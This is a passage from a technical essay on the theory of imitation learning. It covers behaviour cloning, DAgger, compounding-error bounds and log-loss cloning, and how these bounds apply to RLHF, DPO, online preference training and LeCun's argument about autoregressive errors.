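With only a few episodes per round, N must be of order u²T². The convexity assumption suits regularised linear models better than neural networks. The theorem's guarantee is also weak if ε_N is large, which happens when no single candidate policy can copy the expert across all the states the rounds produce.

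DAgger demands a lot from the expert, who has to name the right action in states they did not choose and might never reach. It also requires letting a partly trained policy act, which may be dangerous outside a simulator. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that methods of this kind also neither need nor benefit from information about how bad each action's consequences are. A harmless disagreement with the expert therefore counts as much in training as a disastrous one.

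### Karts and Mario

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human demonstrated the steering on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. The learner was a linear controller that set the steering five times a second from the colours in an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples.

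Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more expert laps. The laps were very similar and contained little information about how to recover from the learner's mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training, and it didn't fall at all after 15. SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that gradually replaces the expert with a random mixture of learned policies, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

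In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The learner received only features of the screen and decided which of four buttons to press. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings contained no examples of getting past an obstacle from right next to it. The interactive methods reached such positions during training and learned to escape from them. DAgger travelled further than SMILe and another interactive method, SEARN, in every setting the researchers tried for SEARN.

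These experiments show the mechanism the theory describes, and they needed far fewer rounds than its guarantee requires. With 1,000 steps per lap, u = 1 and constants set to 1, that guarantee would take about 1,000 rounds, even with unlimited episodes in each. However, a linear controller reading a tiny image can hardly match a human driver in every state. Part of DAgger's advantage may therefore come from fitting a limited model to the states it will encounter, and that part might shrink with a more flexible model.

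### Which quantity the learner matches

DAgger gets a better bound by changing where the learner's errors are measured. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) generalises this to a family of algorithms. It describes imitation as a game in which an opponent picks the function of states and actions on which the learner and the expert differ most, and the learner tries to keep that difference small. The true reward is unknown, but a learner that matches the expert on every function that could be the reward is guaranteed to perform equally well.

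The algorithms differ in what the function represents and whose states they evaluate it on. Some compare rewards, and others compare action values (the total reward that would follow an action). In the table, ε is the remaining difference per step, and the shortfall is how much worse the learner does than the expert.

| Quantity matched | What the learner needs | Upper bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
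| Rewards along each policy's own trajectories | Recordings, and the ability to run its policy | order εT |
| Action values on the expert's states | Recordings only | order εT² |
| Action values on the learner's states | The ability to run its policy and query the expert | order εuT |

Swamy and colleagues also prove that the first two rates are the best possible, because some problems reach them. The guarantee for behaviour cloning contains T² because the method compares actions only on the expert's states.

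ε has a different meaning in each row, so the table doesn't show that matching rewards makes the problem easier. Suppose a learner walks along a cliff for T = 100 steps, and the expert never falls. The learner steps off at the start with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies the expert perfectly. If it falls, it loses 1 at every step, so it loses 10 on average. Its average disagreement with the expert on the expert's states is 0.1/100 = 0.001, and T² × 0.001 = 10. Along full trajectories, the rewards differ by an average of 0.1 per step, because the learner spends a tenth of its time at the bottom on average, and T × 0.1 is also 10.

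The same policy therefore has the same loss under either measure. The advantage of a reward-matching algorithm is that it measures the trajectory difference of 0.1 and can reduce it, whereas a cloning algorithm measures only the action difference of 0.001 and may stop there. But reducing the trajectory difference to 0.001 is harder than reducing the action difference to 0.001.

### A limit that querying cannot beat

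All these bounds take ε as given, but a developer starts with a given number of demonstrations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) therefore bounds the shortfall in terms of N, the number of expert episodes, for problems with |S| states in which the expert's rule may differ at every step.

For a deterministic expert, behaviour cloning has an expected shortfall of at most order

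|S|T²/N.

The proof first shows that the error rate on the expert's states is of order |S|/N, which is roughly the chance of meeting a state absent from the demonstrations. Applying the T²ε theorem to this error rate then gives the result. With 50 states and 50,000 demonstrations, |S|/N is 0.001, so the shortfall for T = 100 would be about 10 if the constant were 1. Doubling the length of the task would require four times as many demonstrations for the same shortfall.

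They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Even if an algorithm can query the expert at every state it visits during N episodes, its shortfall is at least of order |S|T²/N on some problem of this type. At a state not seen in training, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads, so it can only guess. In the hard problems, the learner cannot recover from a wrong guess. The chance of having guessed wrong by step t is then about |S|t/N, and summing this over t gives the factor of T².

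This result is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because the uTε bound improves on T²ε only if the expert can recover from mistakes, and u is of order T in these hard problems. But it means that access to the expert is not enough by itself to remove the quadratic growth.

Rajaraman and colleagues also clarify the older tightness result. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a learner that errs at rate ε has a loss of order T²ε, but behaviour cloning needs only one demonstration to copy the expert perfectly. The example shows that the bound on loss in terms of ε can't be improved, but not that a learner with N demonstrations must have a loss that grows quadratically with T.

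Knowing how actions change the state, as one would with a simulator, does help in the worst case. The 2020 paper gives an algorithm, MIMIC-MD, that copies the expert wherever there are demonstrations. Elsewhere, it chooses actions that keep its distribution over states and actions close to the expert's, so it can plan a way back after a mistake. Its shortfall is at most of order |S|T^(3/2)/N, which would be about 1 instead of 10 in the numerical example. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that this algorithm can run efficiently and that T^(3/2) is the best possible dependence on T for problems with at least three states.

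Knowing that the expert is optimal can help further. For three-state problems with a reward only at the end, the 2021 paper gives an algorithm whose shortfall is of order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of episode length. This again requires knowing how actions change the state. Without that knowledge, an optimal expert is no easier to imitate in the worst case.

### Log loss and shared parameters

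In the worst-case problems, the expert's rule at one step can be unrelated to its rule at the step before, so the learner must learn each step separately. In practice, developers usually train one network and use it at every step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that using one network in this way changes the worst-case result. They analyse behaviour cloning with the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy assigns to the expert's action, and they assume that the set of candidate policies includes the expert's.

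As a simple case, suppose all |Π| candidate policies are deterministic. A policy that disagrees with any recorded action has infinite log loss, so training selects one that agrees with all n demonstrations.

1. Let p be the probability that a given candidate disagrees with the expert at least once during an episode. It agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn).
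2. Adding this up over all the candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that agrees with the data has p ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n.
3. In an episode without disagreement, the learner earns exactly what the expert earns. In any other episode it loses at most R, the largest possible total reward.

The shortfall is therefore at most R ln(|Π|/δ)/n. If the reward is a single point for success at the end, R = 1 and the bound doesn't depend on T. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the bound is linear in T.

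The older analysis of the same method gets an extra factor of T because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. It first bounds the average error per step by about ln(|Π|/δ)/n, then multiplies by RT. The per-step bound is tight when a policy that goes wrong disagrees with the expert at every step of the episode, but multiplying by T is necessary only when the policy disagrees at a single step. Counting episodes that contain any disagreement avoids the extra factor of T.

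If each step has its own rule, the number of candidate policies is the product of the numbers of candidate rules at the T steps, so ln|Π| grows in proportion to T, which brings back the second factor of T. The table gives the rates for deterministic experts, leaving out constants and δ. Its example uses T = 100, n = 10,000 and a million candidates (M = 10⁶), either for the whole policy or for each step.

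| Reward | One rule shared by all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 per episode | ln M/n = 0.0014 | T ln M/n = 0.14 |
| Up to 1 per step | T ln M/n = 0.14 | T² ln M/n = 14 |

Foster and colleagues also compare these rates with those for interactive imitation. For a general set of candidate policies, DAgger's shortfall is of order uT ln|Π|/n. Even when u is constant, this grows linearly with T, as does the shortfall of cloning with shared parameters. They prove that without further assumptions about the candidate policies, interaction can't improve on log-loss cloning, even in problems where mistakes are easy to correct. Interaction can still help when each step has its own rule.

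The assumption that the learner can represent the expert probably failed for the kart that kept falling off the track. If the candidate policies had included the human's, the cloned controller should have improved with more laps of data, and it didn't. Foster and colleagues accept that interaction likely has benefits in practice and think current theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain them.

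They also ran experiments that varied the length of the task, cloning experts trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game BeamRider. They scaled the rewards so that longer episodes didn't count for more. For a given number of demonstrations, the shortfall stayed the same as episodes became longer, or shrank slightly in the Atari game. Length also made little difference overall in simplified tests on text generation, though those results were less clear. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning are probably easier for another network to copy than people are, so these tests favour the theory's main assumption.

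### Experts who act at random

Experts who don't always take the same action are harder to imitate. Suppose an expert chooses between two routes by tossing a fair coin, and one route earns 1 more than the other at each of T steps. The learner estimates the 50% probability from n demonstrations, with a standard error of 0.5/√n. Its expected total reward differs from the expert's by about T × 0.5/√n. Keeping this difference to about 1 takes 2,500 demonstrations for T = 100 and 10,000 for T = 200.

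Foster and colleagues prove that when experts are random and each step can earn up to 1, the number of demonstrations must grow like T² in the worst case, even if all steps share one rule. Log-loss cloning can still achieve linear growth if a condition similar to recoverability holds. In the example, the condition would mean that the choice of route affects only a few steps' worth of reward. As with deterministic experts, querying the expert doesn't help without further assumptions about the candidate policies.

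Randomness in the expert's actions weakens the guarantee less in the tabular problems that Rajaraman and colleagues study. They show that imitating the observed action frequencies gives a shortfall of at most order |S|T² ln(N)/N, which is only a logarithmic factor worse than their bound for deterministic experts. The deterministic bound is already quadratic in T, so there is less room for randomness to make it worse.

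### When no candidate matches the expert

The favourable results for log-loss cloning require the expert's policy to be among the candidates. Real experts may use information that the learner can't see, or follow rules that its model can't express. If a candidate copies the expert perfectly 99.9% of the time but gives zero probability to one action the expert occasionally takes, its expected log loss is infinite, and training will select a different candidate that may be worse overall.

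*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies this case for imitation and for models that generate sequences one element at a time. It measures a learning method by its approximation factor, which is how many times larger the learned policy's error can be than the best candidate's. For methods based on predicting the next element, this factor is at least of order T in the worst case. If the best candidate has an error of 0.001 and T = 100, the learned policy's error can be of order 0.1, no matter how much data is available.

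The paper concludes that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to do substantially better in the worst case, although some improvement may be possible. It leaves open whether access to the expert would help. It also questions whether this measure of the mismatch between candidates and expert is meaningful for training language models, so the factor of T is better evidence of the limits of the theory's guarantees than of the size of errors in practice.

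### Continuous actions

The proofs above count how often the learned policy disagrees with the expert, which works when there are a limited number of actions, such as pressing one of four buttons. The command to a robot arm or a steering wheel can take any value in a range, and a learned policy will almost never match the expert's value exactly. Its error rate ε is then close to 100% and the T²ε bound is useless, so theorists have to measure how far the policy's actions are from the expert's.

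Under that measure, errors can grow much faster than T². Suppose a vehicle is at distance x from its planned path, and its distance at the next step is 0.5x + a, where a is the steering correction. The expert always chooses a = 0, so any deviation halves at each step. If all the demonstrations stay exactly on the path, x is always 0, and the policy a = 0.6x fits them perfectly. But under this policy the next distance is 1.1x, so a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 14 after 100 steps.

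In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that learning algorithms can't avoid this kind of growth in general. They assume that the system is stable, so the effects of disturbances die away exponentially, and that the expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that small changes in the state cause only small changes in the action. Even under these favourable conditions, any smooth, deterministic imitator can have an error when deployed that is exponentially larger in T than its error on the expert's data. The result covers every algorithm that learns only from expert data, including behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning.

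There are two ways to avoid this problem. The expert's demonstrations may cover a wide enough range of states to show how to respond to deviations, which would rule out a = 0.6x in the example. Or the imitator may be more complicated than the expert, for instance by responding abruptly to small changes, using more than the current state, or adding randomness that depends strongly on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues report experiments in which such policies do better. They suggest that this helps explain the success of two popular robotics methods: action chunking, where the policy commits to several actions at a time, and diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise.

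## When the imitation bounds apply to preference-trained policies

The T²ε bound may not apply directly to RLHF. A policy trained on finitely many comparisons will sometimes choose a different token from the optimal policy. If the bound did apply and the policy did this at rate ε, its mistakes would compound and its regret could reach T²ε, which is 250,000ε for a 500-token answer.

Here π* is again the policy with the highest expected true reward, and J is expected total reward, so higher is better. The argument has four premises:

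- The training data show the optimal policy's actions.
- ε is the rate of disagreement on states that the optimal policy visits.
- Each token is a separate action.
- Every token can add to the cost.

Ross and Bagnell's theorem holds for any policy, whatever the training method. The premise about training data lets developers estimate ε from an ordinary test loss. Without that premise, the bound still holds, but the value of ε is unknown.

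| Training method | Data show the optimal policy's actions | Test loss measures ε on its states | Many actions per answer | Reward at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Only if the demonstrators are optimal | Only if the demonstrators are optimal | Yes | Rarely |
| DPO on fixed pairs | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
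| Whole answer as one action | Depends on the data | Depends on the data | No | No, one score |

### Supervised fine-tuning

In the first step of InstructGPT, a model learns to predict contractors' example answers token by token, which is behaviour cloning. Testing the model on held-out examples measures its errors on the states the contractors reached, as the theorem requires. But the bound then limits only how much worse the model does than the contractors, so even a perfect copy of them has regret if they aren't optimal.

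People don't always write the same answer to the same prompt, and the policy that optimises the KL-penalised objective is also random. For a random target, ε has to be the total variation distance between the target and learned policies' next-token probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The proof then works as before, because we can sample from the two policies jointly so that their tokens differ with exactly this probability.

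Foster and colleagues tested the effect of length on a bracket-completion task. A model receives a string containing three kinds of brackets and has to complete it in exactly T symbols, closing every bracket in the right order. It earns 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. The expert was a small GPT-2-style network, and a network with the same architecture but new random weights learned from its outputs. The paper's introduction describes the learner's shortfall in reward relative to the expert as largely independent of length, but the results show that it grew with T for a given number of demonstrations.

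Compounding errors are one possible reason, but Foster and colleagues prefer the explanation that longer strings require a more complicated expert, whose rule is harder to learn. They report that a rough measure of the expert network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also grew with T. In a simulated driving task, this measure grew much less, and performance got only slightly worse with length. Their explanation fits both tasks, but two tasks and a rough measure aren't enough to rule out compounding errors.

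### One score for the whole answer

Chat training usually gives a single score to the finished answer. Suppose the total reward of an answer lies between 0 and R. The learned policy and the target write the same text until they first disagree, which happens with probability at most Tε, and an answer that contains a disagreement loses at most R. The shortfall is therefore at most

R × T × ε.

If every token can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the bound is T²ε. If the only reward is a final score between 0 and 1, then R = 1 and the bound is Tε. For T = 500 and ε = 0.001, T²ε is 250 and Tε is 0.5.

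Both numbers are half of the highest possible reward, which is 1 in one case and 500 in the other. The quadratic bound therefore looks alarming largely because its reward scale grows with the length of the text. Half the reward is still a large loss. To guarantee a shortfall below 0.05 at this length, on the scale where the highest reward is 1, the policy would have to disagree with the target on fewer than one token in 10,000.

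Foster and colleagues note that even with unlimited data, cloning can have a shortfall of order RTε if the best candidate policy disagrees with the expert at rate ε.

Treating the whole answer as one action removes T from the formula. The prompts don't depend on the policy, so a mistake can't lead to an unfamiliar state. The bound is then R times the probability that the answer differs from the target's. But if the policies disagree on one token in 1,000, the probability that a 500-token answer differs can be as high as 50%, which gives the same bound as before. Either way, disagreement is a crude measure of harm, because writing "begin" where the target has "start" counts as a mistake.

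The one-action view also shows that preference training can fail without compounding errors. In the four-action example, the greedy policy made a single decision and still lost more than 1 point of reward about a quarter of the time.

### Fixed pairs don't measure ε

The pairs used for DPO usually come from a reference model or a mixture of older models, so both answers in a pair may differ from what the optimal policy would produce.

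Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. A is the best, and its first word differs from that of B and C. The reference policy gives each answer a third of the time. Labellers compare only B with C, and 73% prefer B. With β = 1, two possible policies compare as follows.

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Comparison loss | Disagreement with π* on the first word |
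|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 27% | 0.582 | 100% |
| 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.693 | 0.2% |

The policy that never gives the best answer has the lowest possible comparison loss, below that of the nearly optimal policy. More comparisons of B with C wouldn't change this. A developer therefore can't get an imitation bound by converting the comparison loss into an error rate and multiplying by T².

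The loss also doesn't show where in an answer the policies differ. DPO adds up each answer's token log-ratios and compares the totals. A total of 2 for a 500-token answer could come from a single token or from 0.004 on every token.

A developer could estimate ε from preference data only if the preferred answer in every pair came from the optimal policy. The preferred answers would then be demonstrations, and the developer could test next-token predictions on them. This is the same as the supervised case, and it doesn't use the rejected answers. For ordinary pairs, regret depends on coverage, as in the bounds for pessimism and KL-penalised training.

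### A bound for learned rewards

Reinforcement learning on a learned reward doesn't copy anyone's actions, so its errors are errors in the reward. For a policy π, let ε′(π) be the average absolute error of the learned reward per step, on the states and actions that π itself produces. Write Ĵ(π) for the expected total learned reward, and let π̂ be the policy that training returns. Its regret splits into three parts:

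J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

- J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) compares true and learned rewards on the same T steps, so it is at most Tε′(π*).
- Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most the optimisation error, meaning the amount by which π̂ falls short of the highest achievable learned reward.
- Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) is at most Tε′(π̂), for the same reason as the first part.

If the per-step error is at most ε′ on the states of both policies, the regret is at most

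2Tε′ + optimisation error.

With T = 500, ε′ = 0.001 and perfect optimisation, the regret is at most 1, out of a possible 500 if each step can earn a reward of up to 1. The bound contains no T² because proving it doesn't require tracking what happens after two policies diverge. But the bound doesn't prove that learning a reward is easier than cloning, because ε′ measures errors in rewards and ε measures disagreements about actions.

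A constant added to all the rewards for one prompt cancels, since both policies answer the same prompts. If the reward model gives only a final score, Tε′ is the average error of that score. The bound is then an average version of the one-step result that an error of at most ε on every action leads to regret of at most 2ε. If training includes a KL penalty, keeping π̂ near the reference policy may lower its learned reward, which adds at most β KL(π*, π_ref) to the regret.

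It is difficult to keep the learned reward's error small on the states π̂ visits. Even good preference data may include answers like the optimal policy's but few like π̂'s, and training favours policies whose rewards are overestimated. If the learned reward is 0.5 too high at each of π̂'s 500 steps, it overestimates the policy's total reward by 250.

Small changes at each token can move a policy far from the data. Suppose π̂ multiplies the reference model's probability for every token of a 500-token answer by 1.01. The whole answer is then 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, times as likely. If 145 is the largest such factor for any answer, an average error of 0.01 in the scores of the reference model's answers guarantees only that the average error on π̂'s answers is at most 1.45. Length therefore still matters, because longer answers are harder to cover.

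### Labelling the policy's own answers

A developer can reduce the error on π̂'s states by repeatedly collecting comparisons of the latest policy's answers and refitting the reward, as in iterated RLHF. This resembles DAgger, which also collects labels on the states the current policy reaches.

DAgger's expert gives the right action in every state, which would mean 500 labels for a 500-token answer. A comparison of two answers gives only one label and doesn't show which token was wrong. DAgger's guarantee also depends on u, which measures how much one wrong action worsens the outcome if the expert takes over afterwards. The bound for learned rewards doesn't include u.

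Another difference is that DAgger starts from recordings of the expert, while comparisons of a policy's own answers may never include the best answer. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a learned reward of 0, while another answer has a true and learned reward of 0.5. The greedy policy always gives the second answer, so its regret stays at 0.5 no matter how many of its own answers people then label. Fixing this requires comparisons that include good answers the policy doesn't yet give.

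Foster and colleagues give some theoretical support for labelling the learner's own behaviour with information about value. They construct two-step problems in which the expert's policy is very complicated, but a learner that sees the cost of each action can succeed after a few episodes of its own. Any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and outputs one of the candidate policies needs far more episodes, even if the recordings include the same cost information. They describe an earlier example of the same kind as somewhat contrived, and because the horizon is only 2, the result is not an effect of long horizons.

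Many methods that developers call "online" collect no new human labels. They sample new answers from the current policy and score them with a reward model fitted to the old comparisons. This is like running DAgger with the expert replaced by a model trained on the expert's old demonstrations. Scoring new answers this way can improve the optimisation, but it can't show whether people would agree with the scores.

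### Offline and on-policy training compared

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why fitting a reward and then optimising a policy works better than fitting the policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons. They prove that the two approaches give the same result if the reward and policy classes are equivalent and optimisation is exact. Samples from the policy add no information about preferences beyond what is in the original data.

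They also doubt that the usual argument for DAgger, that the learner sees its own mistakes and learns to recover from them, applies to language models. A language model can only append tokens, so it isn't obvious that it can recover without some way to backtrack. It can write a correction, but that counts as recovery only if the labeller gives full marks to an answer that contains a mistake and then fixes it.

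In their experiments, language models summarised Reddit posts. Offline DPO trained on human comparisons. For online DPO, a reward model fitted to the same comparisons ranked 25 sampled summaries per prompt, and the policy trained on the best and worst as a new pair. Both versions used the same starting model, loss and settings. With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO's win rate was about 10–12 percentage points higher, and the gap was similar when the researchers used less preference data.

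Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of online training examples by adding prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that the extra samples merely make optimisation easier. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, the data are enough to learn a fairly simple reward, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

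If this is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is as simple as judging. With two-word summaries, the gap shrank to about 1 point. Compounding errors could also explain this result, since they have little room to grow in two words. But the gap also vanished in a test that changed the reward instead of the length, scoring summaries by their word overlap with a human-written one. Compounding errors wouldn't explain that, but the reward model may have learned this metric badly, since it would have to memorise the human summaries.

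*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how often the training answers came from an updated policy. Offline DPO used answers sampled from the starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The semi-online versions updated the answer-generating model to the latest weights every 5, 10 or 100 training steps, and the online version did so after every step. The paper also tested GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

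On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, the starting model got 47.4% right and offline DPO raised this to 53.7%. The semi-online and online methods, including GRPO, all scored between 57.2% and 58.9%, with standard errors of a little over 1 point. Updating the generating model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. The gap between offline and online methods was larger for general instructions. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, with a version of GPT-4 as judge, the win rate was 27.3% for the starting model, 53.2% for offline DPO, 75.2% for GRPO and 83.1% for online DPO.

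The mathematics experiment matches DAgger more closely, because a program checked each new answer against the correct one, so the policy's own answers received reliable new labels. In the instruction experiment, an existing reward model supplied the labels, and another language model was the final judge. Both experiments show that fresh samples help, but neither varied the length of the answers, so they don't show that compounding errors are the reason.

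Shi and colleagues show in theory that on-policy data can help even when the whole answer is a single action. Reward fitting and offline DPO perform equally well when their model classes are equivalent but too small, and on some of these problems online DPO does better than both. This is probably because a limited model can't fit every comparison, and sampling from the current policy puts the weight on the answers that policy gives. If only the policy class is too small, online DPO doesn't always match reward fitting.

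Some results favour offline training. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to adapt a language model to statistics, got better results from DPO than from GRPO. But some of its DPO runs began from different fine-tuned models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the methods themselves. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that offline methods which fix DPO's known faults might close the gap in some settings, and that offline training is much simpler in any case.

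### LeCun's argument

A better-known claim about compounding errors concerns all autoregressive language models, meaning those that write one token at a time and condition each on the text so far. LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, stated it in lecture slides. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

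(1 − e)ⁿ,

which approaches zero exponentially as n grows. The slides call the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

With e = 0.001 and n = 500, the formula (1 − e)ⁿ predicts a 61% chance of a correct answer and so a 39% chance of a wrong one. The Tε bound gives only an upper limit on the chance of a wrong answer, which is 50% for the same numbers. Both describe a task with one final score that a single error ruins, so LeCun's argument is related to the linear bound, not the quadratic one.

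LeCun himself has called the independence of errors a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* The formula needs slightly less than that. If e_t is the chance that token t makes a correct answer impossible, given that one was still possible before it, the exact probability is

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e_n).

This equals (1 − e)ⁿ only if the rate stays constant. If e_t is 1% for the first 100 tokens and zero afterwards, the chance of a correct answer stays at 37% however long the text gets. An error that the model can still correct doesn't count towards e_t on this strict definition, so the model's tokens can differ from an expert's at a much higher rate than e.

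Another way to model recovery is to count every slip as an error and let the model return to a correct state. *Faith and Fate* (2023), a paper that LeCun's slides cite, does this for tasks that apply the same operation repeatedly. Suppose a correct state becomes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a wrong state becomes correct with probability at most c. If s_n is the chance of being correct after n steps, then

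s_(n+1) ≤ (1 − ε)s_n + c(1 − s_n),

and in the long run s_n is at most c/(c + ε). With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.05, this limit is 83%. Without recovery it is zero. In the alternating sequence of the previous section, a second slip corrects the first, so c = ε and the limit is the 50% found there. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and treats the choice between these two models as an empirical question, especially for systems that use a verifier to check their work.

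A comment on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes the related objection that text can move away from the training distribution and still be coherent and true.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors matter mainly at a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives. It cites measurements in which about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context. If 45 of an answer's 500 tokens are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the rest are always right, the answer is correct 64% of the time, compared with 0.7% if all 500 have that error rate.

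But most of this improvement comes from assuming fewer errors. If the same average of five errors per answer falls entirely on the 45 key tokens, each has an error rate of 11%, and the answer is correct only 0.5% of the time. And if key tokens are always 9% of the text, their number grows in proportion to its length, so the chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. They call their account a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all its quantities on one benchmark.

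Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the constant-rate assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. This requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

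The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier outputs with artificial histories containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the share of errors increased. Larger models were no less affected by errors in the history. The mechanism behind the imitation bounds is the same, in that a model does worse in states that its own mistakes have created.

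Models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect and could carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These models differ from the others in both their training and having room to recompute the total, so the comparison doesn't show which difference protects them from their earlier mistakes.
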